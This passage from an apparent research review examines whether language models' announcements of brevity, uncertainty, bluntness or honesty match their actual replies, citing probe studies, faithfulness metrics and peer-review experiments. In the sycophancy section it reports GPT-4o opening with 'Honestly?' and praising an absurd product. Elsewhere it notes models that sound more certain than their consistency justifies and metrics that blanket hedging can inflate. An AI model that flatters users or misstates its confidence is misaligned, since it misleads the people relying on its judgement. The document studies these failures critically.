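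Newer models may have a narrower gap in accuracy between their own forecasts and predictions made from their activations. In *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026), models forecast how many tokens they would use in a single step of a longer task. On software problems, Qwen3.8-27B's forecasts missed by 105.5 tokens on average, while two predictors that read its activations missed by 102.9 and 109.0. On search tasks, the predictors did modestly better than the model, missing by 71.4 and 65.9 tokens against its 76.1. The model's forecasts compare better here than in Dong and colleagues' study, but partly because the predictors were weak too. Across all the stages tested on the software problems, the three methods were only 14 to 19 percent more accurate than always guessing the median of past runs.

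The models were also overconfident. Ouyang and colleagues collected ranges from them that should have contained the true figure 90 percent of the time, but did so only 73 percent of the time for single steps and 52.7 percent for whole tasks. An unqualified "this will be short" may therefore express more certainty than the model's forecasts justify.

### Does the model know its length, or only the type of question?

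A probe could predict answer length from the type of question alone. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) checked this for Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems. Always guessing the median length gave an average error of 58.7 tokens. A simple statistical model that used only the prompt's length and vocabulary reduced the error to 50.5, and a probe on Llama's activations reduced it to 42.3. The wording of the question was therefore enough to achieve about half of the probe's improvement over the median guess.

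No predictor could have been perfect, because the same prompt produces replies of different lengths. When the researchers drew ten new replies to each problem, a reply differed from the median of the other nine by 34.8 tokens on average. *Length Value Model* (2026), which also predicts length before the first token, handles this variation by sampling 64 replies to each prompt and predicting a form of average. An announcement of brevity should likewise be judged against many replies to the same prompt. One long reply after "briefly" may be due to chance, but if most replies to that prompt are long, the announcement had little basis.

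Merzouk and colleagues also followed the length through the reply. If a reply has *T* tokens in total, the number remaining after token *t* is:

*r*ₜ = *T* − *t*

The researchers trained a linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the activations, to estimate *r*ₜ at every position. They compared it with a countdown that started from an estimate made at the end of the prompt and dropped by one with each token. The probe beat the countdown by more than a token in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. So information about length often appears in the activations only after the reply has begun, too late for the model to use it in the opening sentence.

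In another small model, Qwen3-4B, the probe's estimate jumped when the model wrote "Wait", a word that often signals a change of mind. The estimate rose by an average of 73 tokens over 55 occurrences, compared with a fall of about one token at comparable positions elsewhere. If the jump reflects extra work to come, a model could open with "briefly" in line with its early estimate and then need a much longer answer. But the probe may just have learned to raise its estimate whenever it encounters "Wait". The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, and all 55 cases came from replies on which the probe was relatively inaccurate.

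To test whether this information affects the output, the researchers added the probe's direction to Llama-3.1-8B's activations while it solved the mathematics problems. Pushing the activations one way cut the average reply from 227 tokens to 155, and pushing them the other way raised it to 283. So the direction can control length in this case, but the researchers picked the layer and the strength after trying several, and the effects were erratic at two other layers. They also didn't try a random direction for comparison. The experiment doesn't show whether the model normally uses this information to decide when to stop.

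### Keeping count while writing

Even if a model forecasts its answer's length poorly, it could still meet the forecast if it detected that the answer was running long. *Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three small models measure text they have already written. The researchers collected 1,000 summaries of government reports, requesting lengths between 100 and 400 tokens, then gave each summary back to the model that had written it and asked for its length. The models were accurate on short texts, but their errors grew as the texts got longer, whether length was measured in tokens, words or sentences.

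The models also missed their target lengths. Asked for summaries of 100 to 400 words, Qwen3-8B was off by 61 words on average and Llama-3.1-8B by 33. When the targets were in tokens, Qwen3-8B was off by 52 tokens and Llama-3.1-8B by 109. Llama-3.1-8B was also better at estimating words than tokens, so Xiao and colleagues suspected that the models controlled length poorly because they counted poorly.

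To test this, the researchers paused the models at the end of each sentence and inserted a running total of the length so far. The average error fell to 21 words for Qwen3-8B and 16 for Llama-3.1-8B. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because only the counter and the instructions explaining it had changed. However, the smaller Qwen3-4B did slightly worse with the counter on token targets for these summaries, and some replies to open-ended questions reached the right length at the expense of quality.

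Being brief requires much less precision than hitting a word count. A model that misses a 250-word target by 60 words should still be able to write 80 words instead of 400. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, the models stayed close to limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200 words. Poddar and colleagues shortened replies by up to 88 percent by telling models to give only the minimal answer. So when a capable model writes "briefly" and continues for 400 words, it probably could have written less.

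### Models that settle the length first

The models discussed so far write from left to right. A *text-diffusion model* starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block over several rounds. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) asked a model of this kind from Google DeepMind to explain photosynthesis in two sentences. After one round, the model was still uncertain about many of the words, but it gave nearly 100 percent probability to padding, the blank filler that follows the end of a reply, at every position beyond the 55th. The finished reply had 50 tokens.

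These probabilities can be turned into a forecast. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that position *i* contains padding, the expected length is the sum of the probabilities that each position contains text:

*E*[*L*] = Σ (1 − *p*ᵢ)

When the researchers varied the requested number of sentences, this figure tracked the final length closely after one round and almost perfectly two rounds later. However, this case study used only one prompt, and the requested number of sentences already indicates much of the length. *Diffusion Language Models Are Natively Length-Aware* (2026) covers mathematics, coding, instruction following and long-form questions. Its length predictions, taken from the first pass through the model, stayed largely the same when the researchers changed the block size, although a very small block made them uninformative on coding.

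A diffusion model can also revise its first words after working out the rest. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer before the reasoning. It first put 9, then corrected this to 8 after filling in the reasoning. It could in principle correct "this will be short" in the same way, but the researchers didn't test announcements, and they also saw early guesses become fixed before the reasoning was finished. DiffusionGemma also writes longer replies one block at a time, so the opening of a long answer would be final before the later blocks were written.

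### Getting the length into the sentence

When an ordinary model writes "I'll keep this short", its activations probably already contain a rough estimate of the answer's length, but the announcement doesn't have to be based on that estimate. The model may write it because the user's message was casual or because it often opens answers that way. The answer may then be long for separate reasons, including preference training that rewards length.

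Training can improve a small model's forecasts of how long its replies will be. Zheng and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B on 10,000 prompts to output a single number, the length of the longest of four replies to the prompt. Its average error fell from 193 to 63, slightly better than the 73 from a predictor that read the model's activations. But the researchers trained the model to give a number on request, and it's unclear whether similar training would make it use "briefly" more accurately in ordinary conversation.

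The announcement could also come true without the model planning the length in advance, if the model then treated it as a limit. In that case, an opening with a number, such as "in about 100 words", should be more reliable than "briefly". Researchers could test this by making a model begin its answers to the same prompts with each opening and comparing the lengths. For now, a user who needs a short answer is better off setting a word limit, because models follow tight limits well and nobody has shown that they follow their own announcements of brevity.

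## When a model says it is unsure, does the wording match its confidence?

To check an announcement such as "I'm not certain", a researcher has to compare how certain the wording sounds with how consistently the model repeats the claim when asked again. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) introduced the usual way of doing this in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*

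### Scoring a reply claim by claim

Yona and colleagues treat a reply as a list of claims and give each claim *a* two numbers between 0 and 1. The model's *confidence*, *C*(*a*), is the share of fresh answers that don't contradict the claim. The researchers put the question to the model 20 more times, so if five of the new answers contradict the claim, its confidence is 0.75. *Decisiveness*, *D*(*a*), is how likely a reader would think the claim is, judging only by the reply. A flat statement scores close to 1, and "possibly" scores near the middle. An LLM judge estimates this from the hedges. For a reply with *n* claims, the faithfulness score is:

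*F* = 1 − (1/*n*) Σ |*D*(*a*) − *C*(*a*)|

A reply scores 1 if every claim sounds exactly as certain as the model is. It loses marks equally for hedging a claim the model always repeats and for flatly stating a claim the model often changes.

Some fresh answers may not mention the claim. Yona and colleagues (2024) count only contradictions, so these omissions don't lower confidence. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) count an omission as half a contradiction. If half the fresh answers repeat a date and the other half omit it, confidence is 1 by the 2024 method and 0.75 by the 2025 method. The difference hardly matters when the question asks for the date, but it can matter for long replies.

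Decisiveness scores are also imprecise, because readers take the same wording to convey a range of confidence levels. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked native speakers of seven languages to estimate, from an AI model's wording, the probability it assigned to its answer. Each person gave a lower and an upper bound, and the average gap ranged from 0.22 in Italian to 0.29 in Hindi. Italian and Hindi speakers also read the most doubtful phrases as more confident than speakers of the other five languages did. A difference of a few hundredths between two faithfulness scores therefore means little to any one reader.

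### A disclaimer in front of three claims

In an invented example, a user asks about a bridge. The model replies, "I'm not certain about this. The bridge links the port to the old town. It is made of steel. It opened in 1931." In 20 fresh answers, the model always gives the same route and material, but it gives a different year in ten of them. The table shows scores for two kinds of reader, both for this reply and for a version that drops the disclaimer and hedges only the year.

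| Claim | Confidence | Decisiveness: reader ignores the disclaimer | Decisiveness: reader applies it to every claim | Decisiveness: model hedges only the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links the port to the old town | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Made of steel | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Opened in 1931 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| **Faithfulness score** | | **0.83** | **0.77** | **1.00** |

The disclaimer is true of the reply as a whole, since half of the model's fresh answers contradict something in it, but it doesn't identify the weak claim. A reader who responds by trusting everything a little less will doubt two claims that the model always repeats and still trust the year too much. This gives a lower score than ignoring the disclaimer. The model also doesn't deliver the style it announced, because nothing after the first sentence sounds uncertain.

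A longer reply can score high despite this problem. If the model had given the same doubtful year along with nine claims it was sure of, all without hedging, it would have scored 0.95.

A disclaimer's effect depends on how a study scores decisiveness. Yona and colleagues judge each claim's decisiveness from the whole reply, so an opening disclaimer should lower it for every claim. Some later studies score each sentence separately, so a disclaimer may count only for the sentence that contains it. None of the studies in this section reports separate results for opening disclaimers. Their scores mostly reflect hedges attached to a particular claim, such as "I think he was born in 1961".

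### Why researchers average across levels of confidence

A plain average of *F* over many questions rewards a model for getting easy ones. If a model never hedges, *D* is 1 for every claim and *F* simply equals its confidence. A model with an average confidence of 0.9 would score 0.9 without ever expressing doubt. Yona and colleagues therefore sort replies into ten bins by confidence, average *F* within each bin, and then average the bins:

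cMFG = (1/10) Σ *F̄*ᵦ

*F̄*ᵦ is the average score in bin *b*, and cMFG stands for conditional mean faithful generation. A model that always sounds certain now gets about 0.05 in the lowest-confidence bin and 0.95 in the highest, for an overall score of 0.5.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a position paper by Yona and two co-authors, puts state-of-the-art models at a cMFG of 0.5 to 0.7 and treats 0.5 as the score of any strategy whose decisiveness is independent of confidence. But some such strategies score higher. If a model hedged every claim to a decisiveness of 0.5, the average distance from its confidence across the ten bins would be 0.25, and its cMFG would be 0.75. So a score between 0.5 and 0.75 doesn't show that a model hedges the right claims. A researcher also has to check whether decisiveness rises with confidence.

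Many models rarely give low-confidence replies, which leaves some bins empty. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant called cMFG*, which puts the same number of replies in every bin, weights each bin by the range of confidence it covers, and ignores levels of confidence that the model never reaches. Gemini-3.1-Pro averaged 0.54 on cMFG and 0.70 on cMFG*. Blanket hedging can also score higher on cMFG* than on cMFG. If a model's confidence ranges only from 0.6 to 1, a constant decisiveness of 0.8 earns about 0.9 on cMFG*.

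### What prompts can achieve

Yona and colleagues put factual questions to five Gemini and GPT models. Without special instructions, none of the models expressed any doubt, although some often changed their answers. Their scores for matching wording to confidence ranged from 0.52 to 0.57. Asking the models to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70, for Gemini Ultra on PopQA, a set of questions that are often about obscure people and works. Even in the best cases, decisive wording was only weakly correlated with confidence. The models hedged some answers that they gave consistently and did not hedge some that they kept changing.

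*MetaFaith* extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets, including mathematics and science. When the prompt didn't mention uncertainty, the models' average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. The researchers then tried several short requests for hedging and kept the best one for each model on each dataset. The averages rose to between 0.50 and 0.62, and the exact wording of the request made little difference.

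*MetaFaith* is named after its method, a longer system prompt written by another language model. The prompt describes the model as having high "metacognitive sensitivity", meaning a good awareness of its own confidence, and gives examples of uncertain language. It raised average scores by up to 0.30 compared with no request for hedging, and by up to 0.24 compared with a simple request. People preferred the resulting replies to those from the simple request 83 percent of the time.

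For GPT-4o-Mini on PopQA, the score rose from 0.57 with the simple request to 0.75 with the full prompt. When the researchers removed the description of self-awareness and kept the hedging examples, the model still scored 0.68 or 0.69. The other three models in this comparison also kept at least half of their gains. Much of the improvement therefore came from showing the models how to hedge. The improvement could also reflect more hedging in general, since hedging every answer can also earn 0.75.

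### Does a hedge mean the same thing each time?

A model might use "perhaps" differently from human readers but still use it consistently, in which case someone who knew its habits could infer its confidence. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, with 11 datasets. They told the models to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain. For each hedge, they averaged the model's confidence over all the sentences that contained it, treating "no hedge" as its own category. If "perhaps" averaged 0.7 on one set of questions, they could check how close the model's confidence was to 0.7 when it wrote "perhaps" on another set.

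On new questions from the same dataset, the average error was between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model. On other datasets it was between 0.12 and 0.29, so a translation that works for trivia may fail for mathematics. Small errors also mean less than they seem to, because the averages for different hedges were close together. Gemini-3.1-Pro had the smallest errors, but its hedges had very similar averages, and their order changed a lot from one dataset to another (the average rank correlation was 0.32).

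Most of the other models ranked their hedges more consistently, with correlations of about 0.7 to 0.9, but much of that consistency came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the "no hedge" category, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini-2.5-Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, though it didn't fall for the small Qwen3-1.7B. A hedge from one of these models probably indicates less confidence than a flat statement, but the choice between "perhaps" and "likely" adds little information about how confident the model is. If the same applies to openings, "I'm not certain" may express no more doubt than "probably".

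Liu and Cohan also tried a prompt based on *MetaFaith* on four models, and the hedges became harder to tell apart in all four. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the spread of the hedges' averages fell from 29 percent of their mean to 13 percent. This supports the suspicion that such prompts can raise the faithfulness score without making individual hedges more informative.

### Training models to hedge

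A prompt relies on the model to recognise when it should hedge. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) instead chose the hedges themselves and trained models to write them. They sampled ten answers to each of 5,654 PopQA questions and measured how often the other answers contradicted each one. They then matched a hedge to the resulting confidence, such as "possible" for 0.40 to 0.55, "likely" for 0.55 to 0.70 and "certain" above 0.90. Another model worked the hedge into the answer, and the researchers fine-tuned the original model on the results. The method needs no answer key because it teaches the model to express how consistent its answers are, rather than to answer correctly.

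After fine-tuning, the cMFG of OLMo2 13B, a small open model, rose from 0.52 to 0.78 on PopQA questions outside the training set, while its accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points. The fine-tuned model used the full range of hedges, so the gain didn't come from blanket hedging. But more than half of its replies contained "impossible" or "almost impossible", as in "It is almost impossible that Roger Michell directed Two of Us." This wording matches the model's low confidence, since it rarely gives the same name twice, but it reads as a denial. "I don't know" would be more useful, but it earns no credit because cMFG excludes replies that decline to answer.

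Liu, Caciularu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several replies to each question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model attached a number to each sentence, such as 0.60, and earned more reward the closer this number was to its confidence across samples. Other rewards covered accuracy, calibration and format. The model also had to predict how well its numbers would match. Among replies whose numbers matched better than average, training gave extra weight to those where the model had predicted the match accurately. The researchers call this *metacognitive feedback*. Finally, a separate model rewrote the replies, replacing the numbers with hedges.

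The table gives average cMFG* scores over ten datasets.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| *MetaFaith* prompt | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning by Eikema and colleagues' method | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| With metacognitive feedback, confidence as numbers | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| With metacognitive feedback, numbers rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 |

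With a metacognitive prompt, the much larger GPT-5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 0.61 and 0.70. On PopQA, the trained models' numbers followed their confidence at both low and high levels, so blanket hedging doesn't explain the result. However, the trained models learned to state their confidence as a number, and the rewriting model wrote the hedges in the final replies, so the result doesn't show that the trained models learned when to write "I'm not certain".

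### Which gains hold outside the training data?

Eikema and colleagues' model did almost as well on two other question sets, scoring 0.76 on Natural Questions and 0.77 on TriviaQA, but these also contain short factual questions, and the researchers acknowledge that they aren't strictly a different domain. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues tested the same method more widely and concluded that its benefits are largely confined to question answering. Their own figures don't fully fit that conclusion. For Qwen3-8B, the method raised the score by only 0.04 on PopQA, the training task, but by 0.20 on a test of hallucination detection and 0.07 on competition mathematics. On SimpleQA, another set of short factual questions, the score fell by 0.09. The gains vary between tasks, but similarity to the training task doesn't predict them well.

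The reinforcement learning method has stronger evidence of transfer. Its reinforcement stage used only 2,000 PopQA questions, yet both models in the table scored at least 0.81 on each of the other nine datasets. Training on mathematics or hallucination detection instead of PopQA gave similar averages. But the other nine datasets weren't entirely new to the models, because before the reinforcement stage the researchers had fine-tuned the models on about 200 examples from each of the ten tasks, with the measured confidence written after every sentence.

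That preparation can't account for the whole gain, because Qwen3-8B averaged only 0.51 after the same preparation and then ordinary reinforcement learning. A cleaner test would keep some tasks out of both stages. It should also include requests for advice, such as whether to open a bakery, where the model may have no single answer to repeat.

### Confident and wrong

The faithfulness score compares a model's wording with its own consistency, regardless of whether the answer is correct. Suppose a building dates from 1889 and a model answers "1887" without hedging in all 20 samples. Its faithfulness score is 1, although the answer is wrong. Another model might write "It was definitely 1889" but give other years in half its samples. Its wording would be unfaithful even though that answer is right. Researchers call confidence *calibrated* when it matches accuracy, so that about 80 percent of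 the claims with a confidence of 0.8 are true.

Matching a model's wording to its confidence doesn't fix its calibration, and Eikema and colleagues point out that their models can still be confidently wrong. Improving calibration may not help the wording either. In *MetaFaith*, two methods designed to improve calibration cut faithfulness scores from above 0.5 to below 0.3. One of them estimates uncertainty differently, so part of its drop may come from the new estimate rather than the wording. A third method, which only rescales confidence, raised the scores in 8 of 16 cases.

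Different ways of estimating a model's confidence can disagree. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) estimated it in three ways on the same reasoning traces. On a set of very hard expert questions, QwQ-32B's average confidence was 0.82 when estimated from its activations, 0.61 from its token probabilities, and 0.70 from how consistently it repeated each step. The average decisiveness of its wording was 0.55, so it sounded less sure than any of the estimates implied. But it answered only 11 percent of the questions correctly, so it was probably still too confident. The comparison with accuracy is rough, because the estimates apply to individual steps, and a trace can contain many sound steps before a wrong answer. Prompts in the style of *MetaFaith* largely failed to make the wording of such traces more faithful.

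Terranova and colleagues compared several signals of confidence with accuracy on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. The probabilities that the models gave to the answer options were the best calibrated, followed by the consistency of repeated answers, hedges, and confidence scores stated as numbers. Calibration was therefore worse when the models put their uncertainty into words. Stated scores such as "I'm 80 percent sure" were a poorer guide to whether an answer was right than hedges such as "probably", although they look more precise.

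## When a model says it will be blunt, honest or critical, is it?

A researcher can check a stated doubt by asking the question again and seeing whether the answer changes. Announcements such as "I'll be blunt" are harder to check because the tone, verdict and substance of a critical reply can change separately. *Tone* is how harsh the words are. *Verdict* is the overall judgement, such as a rating or a clear no. *Substance* is the real faults the reply identifies.

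In an invented example, a user asks for a review of a two-page report on a school trial, which concludes that a reading app raised pupils' test scores. The report has three faults. The pupils chose for themselves whether to use the app, the summary gives a gain of 12 points where the table shows 8, and the analysis leaves out every pupil who gave up on the app. A gentle review might read:

"This was a pleasure to read. You may want to mention that pupils chose whether to use the app, since keener readers may have been more likely to pick it. I'd give it 5 out of 10."

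A harsh one might read:

"I'll be brutally honest: this is sloppy, lazy work. Pupils chose whether to use the app, so of course the keen readers picked it. 5 out of 10."

The harsh review has the same rating and the same single criticism as the gentle review, so only the tone differs. The table adds two more versions, one that differs from the gentle review only in its verdict and one that differs only in its substance.

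| Review | Tone | Verdict | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | Warm | 5/10 | 1 of 3 |
| "Brutally honest" | Harsh | 5/10 | 1 of 3 |
| Gentle, lower rating | Warm | 3/10 | 1 of 3 |
| Gentle, more thorough | Warm | 5/10 | 3 of 3 |

Whether a review delivers the announced style depends on which quality the model announced. "Blunt" mostly describes tone and a plainly stated verdict, so the harsh review arguably qualifies. "Critical" is more about substance, so the warm review that finds all three faults fits it better. A review is "honest" if its verdict matches the model's own assessment, which readers can't determine from the text alone.

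In practice the parts influence one another. A reviewer who notices the missing pupils has a good reason to lower the rating. A low rating alone could therefore reflect either extra faults or just a stricter manner.

### What a request for criticism does to the score

In *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026) compared model ratings with human ratings for 7,083 submissions to ICLR 2024, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. Each paper had three to five human reviews. One model, DeepSeek-V3.2, rated every paper under ten prompts.

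Five of the prompts varied the tone or depth of the review. The standard prompt asked for a balanced review, and the constructive one told the model to present weaknesses as opportunities for improvement. The critical prompt asked for sceptical scrutiny of assumptions, methods, missing evidence and exaggerated claims. All five told the model not to let the style shift its scores. The critical prompt stated that the style "must NOT mechanically downshift scores".

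On a ten-point scale, DeepSeek's ratings still fell from an average of 1.33 points above the human average under the standard prompt to 0.75 points above it under the critical prompt. The constructive prompt made almost no difference, with ratings 1.30 points above the human average. Even when told to be sceptical, the model rated 70 percent of the papers higher than the human reviewers had, compared with 85 percent under the standard prompt.

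The critical ratings were closer to the human ones, but subtracting 0.58 from every standard rating would have given the same average. Telling strong papers from weak ones is a better sign of critical reading, and the model did not improve at this by the human reviewers' standard. The rank correlation between the model's ratings and the human ratings, which would be 1 if both put the papers in the same order, was 0.423 under the standard prompt and 0.403 under the critical one. For technical soundness, which has its own four-point scale, the correlation fell from 0.348 to 0.229, even though the critical prompt specifically asked for scrutiny of methods.

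Human ratings are an imperfect standard. Two reviewers of the same paper differed by 1.4 points on average, and a model that found real faults the reviewers had missed could match their ranking less closely. Qin and colleagues also analysed only the scores, so their results show that the verdict changed, but not whether the critical reviews sounded harsher or found more faults.

The drop is difficult to interpret because every tone prompt included some version of the instruction about scores, so no condition shows how a request for criticism affects the ratings without it. The instruction may have limited the drop to 0.58 points, or it may have had no effect. The drop also doesn't prove that the model disobeyed. The word "mechanically" rules out lowering scores for the sake of style, but a sceptical reader who finds more problems has a legitimate reason to give a lower score. To separate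 these explanations, researchers would have to run the critical prompt with and without the instruction and count the real faults each review identifies.

The study also used prompts openly designed to make the model stricter. One gave it the role of area chair, a senior role overseeing reviewers, and told it to choose the lower score when undecided between two. Another gave it typical past ratings and told it to form a private rating, then usually subtract about a point before reporting it. The table compares these with a prompt that had guidelines on evidence and ethics but no rule for lowering scores.

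| Prompt | Average rating above the human average | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tone | 1.33 | 0.423 |
| Critical tone | 0.75 | 0.403 |
| Guidelines on evidence and ethics | 1.40 | 0.399 |
| Area chair, lower score when undecided | 0.20 | 0.387 |
| Subtract about a point | 0.05 | 0.321 |

The subtraction prompt matched the human reviewers' average almost exactly, but its ranking was the least accurate of all ten. Both strict prompts changed several instructions at once, so the table can't isolate the effect of any single rule. It does show that a model can be as severe as human reviewers on average without judging individual papers any better.

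The researchers also ran the standard prompt on GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All four models' ratings exceeded the human ratings most for the papers that human reviewers rated lowest. The gap was 2.4 to 3.2 points for papers whose average human rating rounded to 4 or less, and 1.2 to 1.7 points for papers in the middle range. Part of this pattern is statistical, because human ratings are noisy and the bottom group includes some papers that happened to get harsh reviews. Still, a user with a weak draft probably has the most to gain from asking for criticism, provided that the request improves more than the score.

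### Better arguments, but not many bigger faults

In *Beyond Human-Likeness*, Yang, Thelwall and He (2026) studied the text of reviews instead of the scores. They had Gemma3-27B, an open model from Google, review the full text of 11,560 submissions to ICLR 2025. For 600 of the papers, Gemma also wrote a review under an expert prompt, which put more emphasis on matters such as the importance of the research, whether the evidence supports the claims, and alternative explanations. They split the human and model reviews into individual weaknesses and questions, then used a language model to label each one.

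One label separated *high-order* weaknesses, which concern a paper's concepts, contribution, significance or acknowledgement of its limits, from those that concern missing facts or procedures. Another set of labels scored how fully the reviewer argued each point. A bare claim scored 1, a claim with evidence 2, and a claim with explicit reasoning 3. Adding wider backing raised the score to 4, and also engaging with a counterargument raised it to 5.

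| Measure | Human reviewers | Gemma, baseline prompt | Gemma, expert prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weaknesses that are high-order | 0.446 | 0.377 | 0.406 |
| Average argument depth (1 to 5) | 1.58 | 1.77 | 2.96 |
| Share that are high-order and explicitly reasoned | 0.088 | 0.116 | 0.377 |
| Share of questions that guide a revision | 0.437 | 0.364 | 0.307 |

The expert prompt closed less than half of the gap in high-order criticism. It mainly affected argument depth, where Gemma already exceeded the human reviewers and then exceeded them by much more. Gemma's questions also became less likely to point the authors towards a specific improvement. Yang and colleagues call this *formal amplification*, meaning that the reviews gained the outward features of expert criticism without becoming more like human reviews overall.

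The share of serious criticisms can also rise while their number falls. Gemma's baseline reviews averaged about 13.5 weaknesses across all the papers, and its expert reviews averaged about 7.6. If the 600 papers were typical, the expert prompt cut the number of high-order weaknesses from roughly five to three per review. Three well-argued objections may be more useful than five poorly supported ones, but a user who asked for tougher criticism might not expect the review to raise fewer serious problems.

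These measures are limited evidence of substance. The human share of high-order criticism is a point of comparison, not a target, since a paper with a broken experiment needs a comment on procedure. More importantly, none of the labels records whether the fault is real, so an elaborate objection to a correct step in a proof would score well on argument depth. The researchers cite work by Ryu and colleagues showing that reviews can contain criticisms based on unsupported premises or questions already answered in the paper.

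The increase in argument depth also depends on uncertain labels. In the main analysis, Gemma labelled both its own reviews and the human ones. When people checked 150 weaknesses, they agreed with Gemma only 65 percent of the time on whether a weakness contained at least explicit reasoning (κ = 0.31). Agreement was higher on high-order criticism (κ = 0.54), and it improved on both measures when another model, Qwen3-32B, did the labelling. Most differences between human reviews and baseline model reviews kept the same direction when Qwen replaced Gemma as the reviewer, the labeller or both, so the direction of the findings is more secure than their exact size.

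### From requested to announced criticism

Both peer-review studies test criticism that a prompt requested, not criticism that a model volunteered and announced. The prompts also told the models what to look for, such as weak evidence and untested assumptions. An opening like "I'll be critical" gives no such guidance, so it will probably change the rest of the reply less than those prompts did. As with "briefly", the announcement could still help predict a negative verdict if the model tends to write it when it is already likely to give one.

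Criticism also seems harder to deliver than brevity when a user asks for it. In *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) had the small model Qwen3-8B imitate particular users' writing while following one of four style instructions. When the model paraphrased tweets, the "concise" instruction got the highest style scores under every method they tried, while the "critical" and "elaborative" styles were generally harder to control. The critical instruction called for a "sharply critical" style that pointed out flaws directly. Since a paraphrase mostly restates what someone else wrote, these results are better evidence about critical tone than about finding faults.

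### "Honestly?"

The best-known example of a sincerity marker comes from a screenshot that a ChatGPT user posted on Reddit in April 2025. The user had described a plan to sell excrement on a stick as a novelty gift. GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, began its reply with "Honestly?" and called the idea genius.

People often say "honestly?" before an unwelcome opinion, as if deciding whether to be polite. When praise follows instead, the word can make the praise more convincing, because it suggests that the speaker would have been willing to criticise. GPT-4o gave a clear verdict, but the reply lacked substance because the verdict didn't reflect the obvious objections to the product.

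Even so, the screenshot doesn't prove that "honestly" was false, because it doesn't show how GPT-4o would have rated the same plan from a stranger. It is also a single user's anecdote and doesn't show how often GPT-4o gave such replies.

OpenAI did find, however, that an update had made GPT-4o too validating, and it withdrew the update, according to Wu and colleagues' review of verbal tics. The company's standard evaluations and preference signals had not detected the problem. This supports the view that the praise was part of a wider pattern, but it doesn't show that the word "honestly" caused the praise or reliably accompanied it.

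### Anthropic's rule against three words

Anthropic's published system prompts have included a rule against the sincerity markers "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward" for some models and dropped it for others.

| Model and date of prompt | Rule against the three words |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, September and October 2025 | Absent |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | Present, without a reason |
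| Claude Opus 4.7, 16 April 2026 | Absent |
| Claude Fable 5, before September 2026 | Absent |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Present, with a reason |
| Claude Opus 5, as of 9 November 2026 | Present, with a reason |

The rule doesn't appear in the prompts for Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic published in autumn 2025, but by February 2026 it was in the prompt for Opus 4.6. In *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, Willison (2026) found that Anthropic had removed it for April's Opus 4.7. Anthropic gave no reason, and Willison's guess is that "the new model no longer misbehaves in the same way". An AI-generated timeline in jsynowiec's *Evolution of Claude's System Prompts* also dates the rule to February and adds that Sonnet 4.6 had it, but jsynowiec had not verified most of the timeline's findings.

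The rule returned with Fable 5.1, this time with the reason that such words seem disingenuous. That reason is about how the words come across to readers, and Anthropic doesn't claim that answers containing "honestly" were less candid than others. It also published no figures on how often Claude used the word. The prompt that Willison reproduces also describes Claude as "honest by default".

In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) calls the rule a "hot fix" and suspects either that the habit was hard to train out of the model or that someone reported it too late. Either explanation would fit a rule that comes and goes with new models, but both are an outsider's interpretation. Opus and Fable are also separate model lines, so the rule's return doesn't show that Anthropic had trained the habit out and it then came back.

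Anthropic seems to have used its prompts to prevent flattering openings before. According to the AI-generated timeline, the Claude 4 prompts of 2025 forbade the model to begin by calling a question or idea good, fascinating or excellent, but the rule disappeared from the Sonnet prompt in September 2025 and from the Opus prompt in November. Breunig (2025), in *Comparing System Prompts Across Claude Versions*, describes a general cycle in which Anthropic notices an unwanted behaviour and first addresses it in the system prompt.

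Both rules restrict the model's wording but not its verdicts. One instruction in the 2025 prompts came closer to governing substance, but it applied only when a user showed signs of losing touch with reality. Claude was then to state its concerns openly, without sugar-coating them. To comply, the model has to include the concern, while the rule on sincerity markers only requires it to leave out some words.

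A researcher could test the rule's effect by running the same model through the API, where Anthropic's consumer prompts do not apply, and including the rule in half of the runs. Both halves would ask for opinions on the same mix of good and bad plans. If the model dropped the sincerity markers under the rule but gave the same ratings and identified the same faults, the rule would have changed only the wording.

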